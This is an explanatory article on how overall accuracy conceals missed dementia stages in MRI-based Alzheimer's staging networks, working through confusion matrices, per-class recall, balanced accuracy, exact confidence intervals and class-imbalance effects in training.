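# How overall accuracy hides missed stages in deep-learning staging of Alzheimer's disease from MRI

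## MRI staging of dementia and the measures used to score it

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, a decline in memory, reasoning and the ability to manage daily life. Brain tissue dies as the disease advances, and structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows part of that loss. The hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories, shrinks, the cortex thins, and the fluid-filled ventricles in the middle of the brain widen. Doctors use these scans alongside interviews and cognitive tests. Researchers have trained deep neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, to sort the scans into stages of dementia.

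Many deep-learning networks that stage Alzheimer's disease from MRI use four stages: non-demented, very mild, mild and moderate. Researchers usually report overall accuracy, the share of all test cases that a network labels correctly, and figures above 90% are common. But the image collections they use contain very different numbers of cases at each stage. When a stage is rare, a network can miss most of its cases and still score above 90%, because those cases are a small share of the total.

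### What goes in and what comes out

Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention*, describe a network whose input and output are typical. The input is one greyscale picture of 128 by 128 pixels, a single horizontal slice through the head, in which every pixel is a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. Convolutional layers come first: small filters that slide across the picture and respond to local patterns such as edges and texture. They reduce the slice to a grid of 8 by 8 cells, with 256 numbers for each cell. Later layers relate the 64 cells to one another, weight some more heavily than others, and compress them into a single list of 256 numbers. The last layers turn that list into four scores, $z_1$ to $z_4$, one per stage. A function called softmax then rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to 1:

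$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{z_j}}$$

The four results serve as probabilities, and the most probable stage becomes the label. A slice with probabilities of 0.48, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.02 gets the label non-demented, and so does a slice with 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Accuracy and every other measure computed from the labels alone treat the two slices alike.

Studies give their networks different inputs. In *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection*, Zuniga, Orozco-Rosas and Picos (2026) gave ten standard networks slices of 224 by 224 pixels. In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) used the whole three-dimensional scan and maps of grey matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid. They trained their network only to separate people with dementia from people without it, because just two people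 in their data had reached the moderate stage. Neither design includes the patient's age, a memory test or a relative's account.

### What the four stages mean for a patient

The stages follow the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a scale that the Knight ADRC, the Alzheimer's research centre at Washington University in St. Louis, licenses and teaches. A clinician interviews the patient and also someone who knows the patient well, often a relative. The clinician then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgment and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. Each rating measures decline from the person's own usual level, and only decline that comes from cognitive loss. A bad hip that keeps someone at home does not count. The descriptions in Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Table* (2021) come down to this:

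| Stage | CDR | Memory | Outside the home | At home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 0 | No loss, or slight forgetfulness now and then | Independent at work, in shops and in social groups | Home life and interests intact; full self-care |
| Very mild | 0.5 | Slight but consistent forgetfulness | Slight difficulty | Hobbies and home life slightly affected; full self-care |
| Mild | 1 | Moderate loss, worse for recent events, which gets in the way of daily life | No longer independent, though still active in some things | Gives up harder chores; needs reminders about personal care |
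| Moderate | 2 | Severe loss; new information soon disappears | Cannot manage alone | Does simple chores only; needs help with dressing and hygiene |

A person with very mild dementia still washes, dresses and mostly runs a household. A person with mild dementia may look normal to a casual observer but be unable to manage a job or the shopping alone. Professionals recognise moderate dementia easily, according to *MPC-STANet* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), but it is also the stage with the fewest images. The scale also includes severe dementia (CDR 3), which neither of the two common image collections contains.

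Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Rules* combine six ratings into one overall score, with memory carrying the most weight. If at least three of the other five areas have the same rating as memory, that rating is the overall score. If memory is rated 0.5, the overall score cannot be 0, and it rises to 1 if three or more other areas are rated 1 or higher. For example, a patient rated 0.5 for memory, 1 for two other areas and 0.5 for the remaining three has an overall score of 0.5, or very mild dementia. If the clinician had rated one more area 1, the same patient would have a score of 1, or mild dementia.

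Clinicians agree on these scores fairly well. *Mini Mental State Examination and Logical Memory scores* cites work with older people living in the community in which reliability was 0.95 between raters for the overall score and 0.80 when raters repeated the assessment (1 would be perfect). Some disagreement remains, so a patient near the border between two scores can be scored on either side. Drug trials often reduce this problem by adding the six ratings into a total from 0 to 18, as *The iADRS as an integrated measure of cognition and function* describes, but four-class image labels keep only the coarse overall score.

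### The labels come from the clinic

The best-documented source of staged scans is OASIS-1, the first release of the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies, which includes 416 people aged 18 to 96. Marcus, Wang and colleagues (2007) explain in *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)* that clinicians diagnosed and staged dementia without using the scan, relying mostly on reports of gradual decline from a relative or other informant. The assessment and the scan were 105 days apart on average, and between 443 and 635 days apart for three patients with Alzheimer's disease.

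Because the dementia label comes from an interview, a correct prediction from MRI means that two separate kinds of evidence agree. If radiologists had staged the patients from the images, a network could score well by reproducing their reading habits. However, the images may not contain enough information to determine the stage. Healthy brains shrink too; Marcus and colleagues note that whole-brain volume starts to fall in early adulthood and falls faster in old age. A healthy 85-year-old and a 70-year-old with very mild dementia may look much alike on a slice, so better engineering may not eliminate all of a network's errors in telling these two groups apart.

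The diagnoses behind the OASIS labels are reliable. Everyone with a CDR above 0 also had a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease, according to OASIS's *Cross-Sectional Data Across the Adult Lifespan* (2007), and Marcus and colleagues report that examination of brain tissue confirms diagnoses of this kind in 93% of people. Outside OASIS, however, the same stage names may cover different people. For example, a person at CDR 0.5 may be classed as having mild cognitive impairment, a category short of dementia. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) warns that diagnostic criteria differ between studies, so OASIS labels have no strict equivalent in ADNI and AIBL, two other large collections of brain scans.

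### Two image collections, and which stage is rare in each

Four-stage studies repeatedly use the same two collections of MRI slices, both available on the data-sharing website Kaggle. The class counts below for the smaller collection (the Kaggle set) come from Kumar and Shastri (2025), in *Alzheimer MRI Preprocessed Dataset*, and those for the larger one (the OASIS set) come from Zuniga and colleagues.

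| Stage | Kaggle set | Share | OASIS set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 3,200 | 50.00% | 67,222 | 77.77% |
| Very mild | 2,240 | 35.00% | 13,725 | 15.88% |
| Mild | 896 | 14.00% | 5,002 | 5.79% |
| Moderate | 64 | 1.00% | 488 | 0.56% |
| Total | 6,400 | 100% | 86,437 | 100% |

The stage labels in the Kaggle set are probably CDR scores from OASIS-1, but their origin is poorly documented. Kumar and Shastri, who published a copy of the set, say only that the images came from several websites, hospitals and public repositories, and do not say who staged the patients or how. Li (2026), in *Augmented Alzheimer MRI 4-Classes Dataset*, credits the images of a similar Kaggle set to ADNI. However, *XDementNET (2025)* reports that the four classes come from 100, 70, 28 and 2 people, with 32 slices each, and the last three counts exactly match the number of people in OASIS-1 at CDR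 0.5, 1 and 2. The files carry no patient identifiers, so nobody can confirm the source from them.

The OASIS set does come from OASIS-1, but its healthy class is doubtful. Sifat and colleagues found that only 235 of the 416 participants have a CDR score, and that 135 of those score 0. Yet the set's non-demented class contains slices from 285 people. Whoever made the set seems to have counted people without a score as healthy. All 198 participants aged 60 or over have a score, so the unscored ones are all younger, many of them in their twenties. Everybody with dementia in OASIS-1 is over 60. A network can therefore get a large part of the non-demented class right by telling young brains from old ones, which is much easier than staging dementia.

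The rare stages differ between image collections. In the Kaggle set, more than a third of the images show very mild dementia, and only the moderate class is tiny. In the OASIS set, fewer than one in six images show very mild dementia and fewer than one in seventeen show mild dementia. The Kaggle set has 1.4 non-demented slices for each very mild slice, while the OASIS set has 4.9. These proportions reflect recruitment and the decisions of the people who cut and sorted the slices, so they are a poor guide to how often doctors see each stage.

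### From a table of answers to a score

Suppose a classifier has assigned a stage to each of 200 test scans. The numbers here are invented, with proportions close to those of the OASIS set. A confusion matrix is the table of true labels against predicted labels, in counts. In the usual layout, which scikit-learn's *Model evaluation* (the guide to a popular Python library for machine learning) also uses, each row is a true stage and each column a predicted one:

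| True stage | Predicted non-demented | Predicted very mild | Predicted mild | Predicted moderate | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 159 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Very mild | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Mild | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 16 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total predicted | 171 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 200 |

Write $C_{kj}$ for the number of cases whose true stage is $k$ and whose predicted stage is $j$. The correct answers are the entries $C_{kk}$ on the diagonal. The support of a stage, $n_k$, is its row total, the number of test cases that truly belong to it. $N$ is the number of test cases and $K$ the number of stages. Overall accuracy is the diagonal divided by everything:

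$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_k C_{kk}}{N} = \frac{159 + 8 + 15 + 1}{200} = 91.5\%$$

Recall asks how many of the cases that truly belong to a stage received that stage's label. It uses one row. Precision asks how many of the cases with a given label truly belong there, and it uses one column:

$$R_k = \frac{C_{kk}}{n_k} \qquad\qquad P_k = \frac{C_{kk}}{\sum_j C_{jk}}$$

For very mild dementia, the classifier's precision is 8/10, or 0.80, but its recall is 8/20, or 0.40. Most of the scans it labels very mild are correct, yet it misses 12 of the 20 patients at that stage, which precision alone does not show. The gap is wider for moderate dementia, where precision is 1.00 because the only scan labeled moderate was correct, while recall is 0.25.

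F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower value than an ordinary average would:

$$F1_k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}$$

The F1 for very mild dementia is 0.533, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.60. The F1 of a single class always lies between its precision and its recall, so readers can quickly check published tables. For moderate dementia, Liu and colleagues report a recall of 95%, a precision of 94% and an F1 of 93%, a combination that rounding cannot explain.

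A macro average is the plain mean of a per-class measure, with every class counted equally. A weighted average counts each class in proportion to its support. With $M$ standing for precision, recall or F1:

$$\text{Macro-}M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k M_k \qquad\qquad \text{Weighted-}M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k M_k$$

Balanced accuracy is another name for the macro average of recall. For the invented classifier the full set of results is:

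| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 0.930 | 0.994 | 0.961 | 160 |
| Very mild | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.533 | 20 |
| Mild | 0.833 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 16 |
| Moderate | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 4 |
| Macro average | 0.891 | 0.645 | 0.694 | 200 |
| Weighted average | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.901 | 200 |

The same 200 predictions give an accuracy of 91.5% but a balanced accuracy of 64.5%. The macro-averaged precision is high, at 0.891, mainly because a quarter of its weight goes to the perfect score for moderate dementia, which is based on one scan.

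Only the confusion matrix shows the direction of the errors, which these summaries omit. In it, 16 of the 17 errors lie to the left of the diagonal. These are cases of under-staging, in which a patient is assigned a less severe stage than the true one.

A second classifier might find all 20 very mild cases but wrongly label 13 of the 160 non-demented people as very mild, while labelling the mild and moderate scans as the first does. Like the first, it would make 17 errors and have an accuracy of 91.5%. Its recall for very mild dementia would be 1.00, and its precision 20/34, or 0.59. In a clinic, 12 patients would go home with a false all-clear if the first classifier were used, and 13 people without dementia would be called in for further tests if the second were used.

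### Why a missed stage barely moves accuracy

The definition of recall rearranges to $C_{kk} = n_k R_k$: the number of correct answers for a stage is its support times its recall. Put that into the formula for accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_k C_{kk}}{N} = \frac{\sum_k n_k R_k}{N} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, R_k$$

The fraction $n_k/N$ is the stage's share of the test set, so accuracy is the sum of each stage's share times its recall. In the invented example, the four terms are 0.795, 0.040, 0.075 and 0.005, which add up to 0.915. The moderate class contributes 0.5 percentage points to accuracy, and would contribute 2 with perfect recall.

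When a network misses every scan of a stage, its accuracy falls by that stage's share of the test set. Missing every moderate scan lowers accuracy by 64/6,400, or 1 percentage point, on a test set with the proportions of the Kaggle set, and by 488/86,437, or 0.56 of a point, on one with the proportions of the OASIS set. A network that got everything else right would therefore score 99% on the first and 99.4% on the second. With the OASIS proportions, a network that never used the labels mild or moderate could still reach 93.6%.

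The majority-class baseline is the accuracy obtained by giving every case the most common label, without using the scan. It is 50% on the Kaggle set and 77.8% on the OASIS set, so an accuracy of 80% is a large improvement over the baseline on Kaggle but a small one on OASIS. Labeling every case this way gives a balanced accuracy of 25% on both sets, because recall is 1 for one stage and 0 for the other three.

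The identity also settles how much a reported accuracy guarantees about one stage. The recalls of the other stages cannot exceed 1. So if $s_k$ is the share of stage $k$ and $A$ the accuracy, then $A \le (1 - s_k) + s_k R_k$, which rearranges to

$$R_k \ge 1 - \frac{1 - A}{s_k}$$

When the error rate $1 - A$ is larger than the stage's share, the right-hand side is zero or less and the accuracy guarantees nothing. For test sets with the same proportions as the two collections, the lowest possible recall is:

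| Stage | Kaggle set, 90% accuracy | Kaggle set, 95% accuracy | OASIS set, 90% accuracy | OASIS set, 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very mild | 71% | 86% | 37% | 69% |
| Mild | 29% | 64% | 0% | 14% |
| Moderate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are worst cases, and a real network spreads its errors over several stages. They still show what a reader can safely conclude from accuracy alone. An accuracy of 90% on the Kaggle set means that the network correctly identified at least half of the very mild cases, but the same accuracy on the OASIS set does not guarantee this.

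Some papers report recall alongside accuracy, but weighted-average recall adds no information because it has the same formula as accuracy, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k R_k$. The scikit-learn documentation for *recall_score* states that the two are equal. A results table that lists 91.5% for both accuracy and weighted recall therefore reports one measurement twice. Weighted precision and weighted F1 are separate quantities, but the most common stage dominates them too. Deenadayalan and colleagues, for example, report an accuracy of 0.9594 and a weighted F1 of 0.9592. Researchers can usually get the per-class figures with one line of code, since scikit-learn's *classification_report* lists precision, recall, F1 and support for each class.

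Balanced accuracy does not depend on class shares. With four stages, missing one completely lowers the score by 25 points, however few cases that stage has. But the score is unstable when a stage has very few test cases. Sufian (2025), in *Advancing Alzheimer's Disease Detection in Clinical Settings*, published a four-class collection that also has 6,400 images, already split into training and test sets. If its class totals are those of the Kaggle set, 52 of the 64 moderate images are in the training set and only 12 remain for testing. Deenadayalan and colleagues had nine moderate images in their test set, so a single changed answer moves the recall for that stage by 11 percentage points and the balanced accuracy by almost 3. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient and Cohen's kappa, which allow for class imbalance or chance agreement, but neither can make up for having only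 nine moderate images.

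## A model with 93% accuracy that found two of six very mild cases

Recall is unstable when a test set has nine moderate images, and the test set in *An Ensemble of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Islam and Zhang, 2017) had only two. Most researchers at the time trained networks only to separate patients from healthy people, but Islam and Zhang sorted OASIS-1 scans into all four stages and reported an accuracy of 93.18%. A longer journal article, *Brain MRI analysis for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Islam and Zhang, 2018), describes the same system and results. Both papers include precision, recall, F1 and support for every stage, and the test set is small enough that a reader can work out most of the confusion matrix by hand.

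### Three networks and a vote

The system is an ensemble of three networks that each assign a stage to the same scan, and the stage with the most votes becomes the label. The networks are DenseNet-121, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-169, named for their number of layers. In a DenseNet, every layer receives the output of all the layers before it. Because OASIS-1 has only 416 people, Islam and Zhang started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of everyday photographs. They then trained the networks further on three square patches from each scan, one each from the horizontal, frontal and side-on planes.

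They also used class weights, which penalize errors on rare stages more heavily during training. They credit the system's success to these weights but report no run without them, so these papers don't show how much the weights contributed.

The ensemble's results on 88 test cases were:

| Stage | Support | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 73 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Very mild | 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
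| Mild | 7 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Moderate | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Avg/total | 88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

### Working back to the patients

Multiplying each stage's recall by its support gives 73, 2, 6 and 1 correct answers. These add up to 82, and 82/88 is 93.18%, the reported accuracy. Dividing each stage's correct answers by its precision shows that the model assigned 75, 2, 9 and 2 cases to the four stages. These add up to 88, so the reconstruction accounts for every case.

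| Stage | Cases | Correct | Received this label | Missed | Wrongly received this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 73 | 73 | 75 | 0 | 2 |
| Very mild | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mild | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 88 | 82 | 88 | 6 | 6 |

Always predicting the majority class would be correct in 73 of 88 cases (83.0%), a baseline that neither paper gives. The ensemble classified nine more cases correctly, all of them people with dementia. Its balanced accuracy is 67.3% and its macro F1 is 0.68, both about 25 points below its accuracy.

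The accuracy also doesn't show whether a model can detect very mild dementia. The ensemble made six errors, and the test set had six very mild cases, so a classifier that missed all six and labelled everyone else correctly would have had the same 93.18% accuracy.

Precision and recall do not fix which wrong label each missed patient received, but here they leave few possibilities. Nobody without dementia received a dementia label, so all six errors are patients with dementia at the wrong stage or with no dementia at all. Only four arrangements fit the totals:

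| Arrangement | Labels of the four missed very mild cases | Label of the missed mild case | Label of the missed moderate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 non-demented, 2 mild | Moderate | Mild |
| B | 1 non-demented, 2 mild, 1 moderate | Non-demented | Mild |
| C | 1 non-demented, 3 mild | Moderate | Non-demented |
| D | 3 mild, 1 moderate | Non-demented | Non-demented |

In every arrangement, under-staging accounts for two or three of the six errors, and at least two of the four missed very mild cases were labelled too severe. So although the ensemble staged only two of the six very mild patients correctly, it labelled at least four of them as having some form of dementia. A very mild patient labelled mild will probably still see a specialist, but one labelled non-demented may not.

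Across all three dementia stages, the ensemble labelled 13 of the 15 patients as demented, and it labelled none of the 73 healthy cases as demented. That is a good result for a small data set, although some of the healthy cases were probably young adults and easy to recognise. Islam and Zhang also deserve credit for publishing the per-class results, without which readers could not have known that the model missed most of the very mild cases.

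The 2018 paper's abstract describes "superior performance for early-stage diagnosis", and its conclusion calls the network very beneficial for that purpose. These claims are hard to defend because very mild dementia is the earliest stage in the data, and the ensemble's recall was lower for it than for any other stage.

### Why the 93% recall is not a detection rate

Islam and Zhang report 94% precision, 93% recall and a 92% F1 next to the accuracy. The recall is the weighted average from the bottom row of the table, which equals accuracy by definition, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system finds 93% of people with dementia. The non-demented class alone contributes 73/88, or 83 of the 93 percentage points, so the weighted recall would still have been 83% if the ensemble had missed every patient with dementia.

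Three other figures come closer to what a reader probably wants to know:

- The ensemble labelled 13 of 15 patients with dementia as having some stage of it (87%).
- It gave the correct stage to 9 of those 15 patients (60%).
- It gave the correct stage to 2 of the 6 patients with very mild dementia (33%).

The bottom row is easy to misread because of its name. An older version of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.classification_report* has the same row, "avg / total", with no mention of weighting. In its example, recall is 1.00 for two classes and 0.00 for the third, which has one of the five cases. The plain mean would be 0.67, but the row gives the weighted mean, 0.80. From version 0.20, the report has separate rows for the macro and weighted averages, as a mailing-list message titled *Micro average in classification report* shows. Judging by the layout of their tables, Islam and Zhang's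 papers both predate wide use of separate rows, so Islam and Zhang may not have caused the ambiguity.

A reader can sometimes spot a weighted average from the numbers alone. The ensemble's overall F1 of 92% is lower than both its precision and its recall, which cannot happen for a single class. According to scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.metrics.recall_score*, weighted averaging can have this effect.

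The difference matters when Islam and Zhang's 2017 paper compares the ensemble with an earlier method based on image texture, which had 75.71% accuracy, 63.84% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 77.92%. That F1 is the harmonic mean of the earlier method's precision and recall, so its figures almost certainly describe one class, presumably the patients. The ensemble's 93% recall is an average over four classes. If the ensemble were also scored on detecting any dementia, its recall would be 87% and its precision 100%. It would still look better overall, but its recall would be 13 points below the earlier method's instead of 7.

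### The network that never found a very mild case

Islam and Zhang also published a table for each of the three networks. The same arithmetic recovers the counts:

| Classifier | Correct of 88 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Very mild found | Patients labelled with any dementia | False alarms among 73 healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81 | 92.0% | 67.5% | 3 of 6 | 14 of 15 | 1 |
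| DenseNet-161 | 71 | 80.7% | 30.8% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 15 | 4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 78 | 88.6% | 62.7% | 2 of 6 | 14 of 15 | 3 |
| Ensemble | 82 | 93.2% | 67.3% | 2 of 6 | 13 of 15 | 0 |

DenseNet-161 found no very mild or moderate cases, and it labelled nine of the 15 patients non-demented. Its accuracy was still 81%, although labelling everyone non-demented would have got two more cases right. Its balanced accuracy of 30.8% shows the failure clearly, since that majority-class baseline scores 25%.

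DenseNet-161 never recognised a very mild case, so the three-network ensemble could reach a correct majority for one only when both of the other networks recognised it. On its own, DenseNet-121 found three very mild cases, while the ensemble found two and labelled one more person with dementia as healthy. The vote removed DenseNet-121's one false alarm and raised accuracy by a single case, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy would take the ensemble. A memory clinic might well prefer DenseNet-121, although the differences are one patient each and could easily be chance.

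In the 2018 paper, Islam and Zhang added two deeper networks, and neither found a very mild or a moderate case. So three of their five networks missed both stages entirely, in spite of the class weights. Ensembles of four and five networks reached 78% and 77% accuracy, below the 83% baseline. (The table for one of the deeper networks has a recall of 0.60 for seven mild cases, which no whole number of patients can produce, so its counts are not recoverable.)

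Islam and Zhang write that they chose the three networks in their final system because these were the top performers in their tables. The class counts in those tables all match the 88-case test set. If they did choose this way, they used the same cases to select the system and to score it, which tends to make the score too high. The size of the effect is unknown.

### What two out of six can establish

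The recall of 0.33 for very mild dementia comes from six people. Another six people might have given a recall of 0 or 0.67. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true recalls reasonably compatible with the result.

The textbook formula takes the observed proportion $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. The approximation behind it fails for tiny classes. For two of six it gives a range from −4% to 71%, and for one of two it gives −19% to 119%. For DenseNet-161, which found none of the six, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, implying that the network could never find a very mild case, which six patients are too few to show.

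The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids the approximation. Suppose the true recall is $p$ and each case is an independent trial. The probability of finding exactly $i$ of $n$ cases is then $\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$. If the network found $k$ cases, the lower limit $p_L$ is the recall at which finding $k$ or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit $p_U$ is the recall at which finding $k$ or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

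$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The moderate class is small enough to solve on paper. The network found one of two cases. The probability of finding at least one is $1-(1-p_L)^2$, and setting this to 0.025 gives $p_L = 1-\sqrt{0.975}$, or 1.3%. The probability of finding at most one is $1-p_U^2$, which gives $p_U=\sqrt{0.975}$, or 98.7%. Software does the same for the larger classes:

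| Measure for the ensemble | Count | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 82 of 88 | 93.2% | 85.7% to 97.5% |
| Recall, non-demented | 73 of 73 | 100% | 95.1% to 100% |
| Recall, very mild | 2 of 6 | 33.3% | 4.3% to 77.7% |
| Recall, mild | 6 of 7 | 85.7% | 42.1% to 99.6% |
| Recall, moderate | 1 of 2 | 50.0% | 1.3% to 98.7% |
| Any dementia label given to a patient | 13 of 15 | 86.7% | 59.5% to 98.3% |

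The whole interval for accuracy lies above the 83% baseline, so the ensemble learned something about dementia from these scans. The result for moderate dementia is nearly uninformative, since it rules out only a network that almost always or almost never recognises the stage. For very mild dementia, the data are compatible with a network that finds one patient in twenty and with one that finds three in four, so this test can't establish whether the ensemble generally misses two thirds of these cases or is good at finding them. DenseNet-161 found none of the six, which is compatible with any recall up to 46%.

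Only more test cases can make the recall estimate more precise. Estimating a recall of about one third to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 85 cases of that stage, more than the 70 people with very mild dementia in all of OASIS-1.

Exact intervals account only for chance in which cases landed in the test set, and they assume that the cases are independent. If the test set included several images of the same patient, the true uncertainty would be larger.

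A more recent experiment gives some idea of where in the 4% to 78% range the true recall of Islam and Zhang's ensemble might lie. Li, Ung and Correia (2026), in *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI*, trained networks to separate CDR 0 from CDR 0.5. They used only the OASIS-1 participants who have a CDR score, which removes nearly all the young adults, and kept each person's images together in either training or testing. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, where guessing gives 0.5. A small network trained from scratch reached 0.51, and one that used features learned from ImageNet reached 0.60. Networks that separate the two groups this poorly can find most very mild patients only by also flagging many healthy people. These networks were deliberately simple and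 saw seven slices per person, so others may do better, but a true recall near the top of the range looks unlikely for the ensemble.

### Which cases were in the test

Islam and Zhang report the same per-class tables for the three networks and the ensemble in both papers, but they describe the evaluation differently. In the 2017 paper, they say they used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data in turn, with 70% of the data for training and 10% for validation. In the 2018 paper, they describe a single split into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and they remark that cross-validation takes too long for deep networks.

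The numbers fit a single test set much better than five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation tests every case once, so the supports in pooled results would add up to the whole data set. An average over five folds would rarely produce recalls that all match whole numbers of cases out of 6, 7 and 2. Pooling five folds would have let Islam and Zhang test all 70 people with very mild dementia. If the ensemble had found 23 of them, the recall would still have been one third, with an interval of roughly 22% to 45%.

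The papers also differ on which network failed. The 2017 paper reports the results for DenseNet-161, but the 2018 paper reports the same results for a network that has 169 layers by the 2017 paper's formula.

It is also unclear what counts as a case. A fifth of 416 people is 83, not 88. But Marcus and colleagues scanned 20 young participants a second time, making 436 sessions, a fifth of which is 87. If each case is one session, both people with moderate dementia in OASIS-1 were in the test set, leaving none for training. Yet the ensemble labeled one of them correctly. Either that was luck, or the cases are not sessions and the networks had already been trained on images of the same person. The papers do not give enough information to tell which.

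The test set also had unusually few people with very mild dementia, with six instead of the roughly 14 expected in a random fifth of the sessions. That shortage raised the accuracy. If the test set had matched the stage proportions of OASIS-1 as a whole (316 non-demented, 70 very mild, 28 mild and 2 moderate), the ensemble's accuracy would have been about 88% with the same recall for each stage.

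### How later authors cite the figure

The per-class table has been public since 2017, but three later publications that cite the system report only its accuracy. The review *Neural Networks for the Detection of COVID-19 and Other Diseases* lists the 93.18% alongside accuracies of 94.48%, 96% and 98.8% from other studies of Alzheimer's disease. One of those studies used different classes and a different collection of scans, and the review gives no class sizes for any of them.

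*Hybrid Topological and Deep Feature Fusion* (Ahmed, 2026) compares the 93.18% with a new model's 99.93%. Ahmed calls the older result moderate and suggests that the ensemble did not model subtle differences between the stages well enough. Islam and Zhang's per-class table supports that suggestion for very mild dementia, but Ahmed does not cite it. The comparison of accuracies means little because the majority-class baseline is 32% on Ahmed's data (5,000 non-demented, 5,000 very mild, 5,002 mild and 488 moderate images) and 83% on Islam and Zhang's. Ahmed also lists their split as 90% training and 10% testing, but in the 2018 paper the 9:1 ratio separates training data from validation data, and the test set is a fifth of the whole dataset.

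The review *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* marks the accuracy of 0.931 as over-optimistic because the classes are severely imbalanced, which it defines as one class being less than half the size of another. It also notes that Islam and Zhang do not make clear whether they scored slices or people. The review found no data leakage in the 2018 paper, but it did not count choosing a network design through repeated testing as leakage. Its warning is correct, but its summary table shows only that the accuracy is too high, not that the errors fell mainly on people with very mild dementia.

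## One network trained with and without remedies for class imbalance

Islam and Zhang credited their ensemble's success to class weights but never trained it without them. Deenadayalan and colleagues made that comparison by training one network five times on the same split of the Kaggle dataset, once with no remedy for class imbalance and once with each of four remedies. They reported recall for every stage.

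After its convolutional layers, their network has a bidirectional long short-term memory layer (BiLSTM) that reads the 64 cells of a slice as a sequence in both directions, then an attention layer that weights the cells. The researchers put 4,480 slices in the training set, 960 in a validation set used to choose the best version of the network, and 960 in the test set. They rebalanced only the training slices, after the split. Resampling before the split can put versions of the same image in both the training and test sets, a flaw that *ADD-Net+* (2026) corrects in an earlier network.

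With no remedy, the network labelled 605 of the 960 test slices correctly, an accuracy of 63.0%:

| Stage | Training slices | Test slices | Correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 2,240 | 480 | 338 | 0.70 |
| Very mild | 1,568 | 336 | 263 | 0.78 |
| Mild | 627 | 135 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 45 | 9 | 0 | 0.00 |

The network's accuracy was 13 percentage points above the majority-class baseline of 50%. But it correctly staged four of the 144 slices showing mild or moderate dementia, and its balanced accuracy was 37.9%.

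### How the common stages dominate training

A network starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. If $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to the true stage of image $i$, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

An image adds 0.1 to the sum if the network assigns its true stage a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it assigns 0.01. Every image counts once, so a stage with 2,240 images has about 50 times the influence of a stage with 45.

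The imbalance lowers the score for moderate dementia from the first training step. For one image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the true stage and $p_k$ otherwise. An untrained network gives each of the four stages a probability of about 0.25, so each of the 45 moderate slices pushes the moderate score up with a strength of 0.75 (about 34 in total), while each of the other 4,435 slices pushes it down with a strength of 0.25 (about 1,109 in total). The downward push is 33 times stronger, and much of it acts on parts of the network that all images share, such as the constant term in the score. The network therefore learns very early to give "moderate" a low score on almost any scan. The pushes on the constant term balance only when the average predicted probability of moderate dementia has fallen to 1%, that stage's share of the training set.

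Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the minority initial drop. They trained a network on two classes with a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first pass through the data, recall for the common class rose to 1 and recall for the rare class fell to 0. They also worked out when a training step helps the rare class at all. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the rare and common classes, that is, the directions in which each class's loss rises fastest, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between them. A small step against the sum of the two gradients lowers the rare class's loss only if

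$$1 + \frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert}\cos\alpha > 0$$

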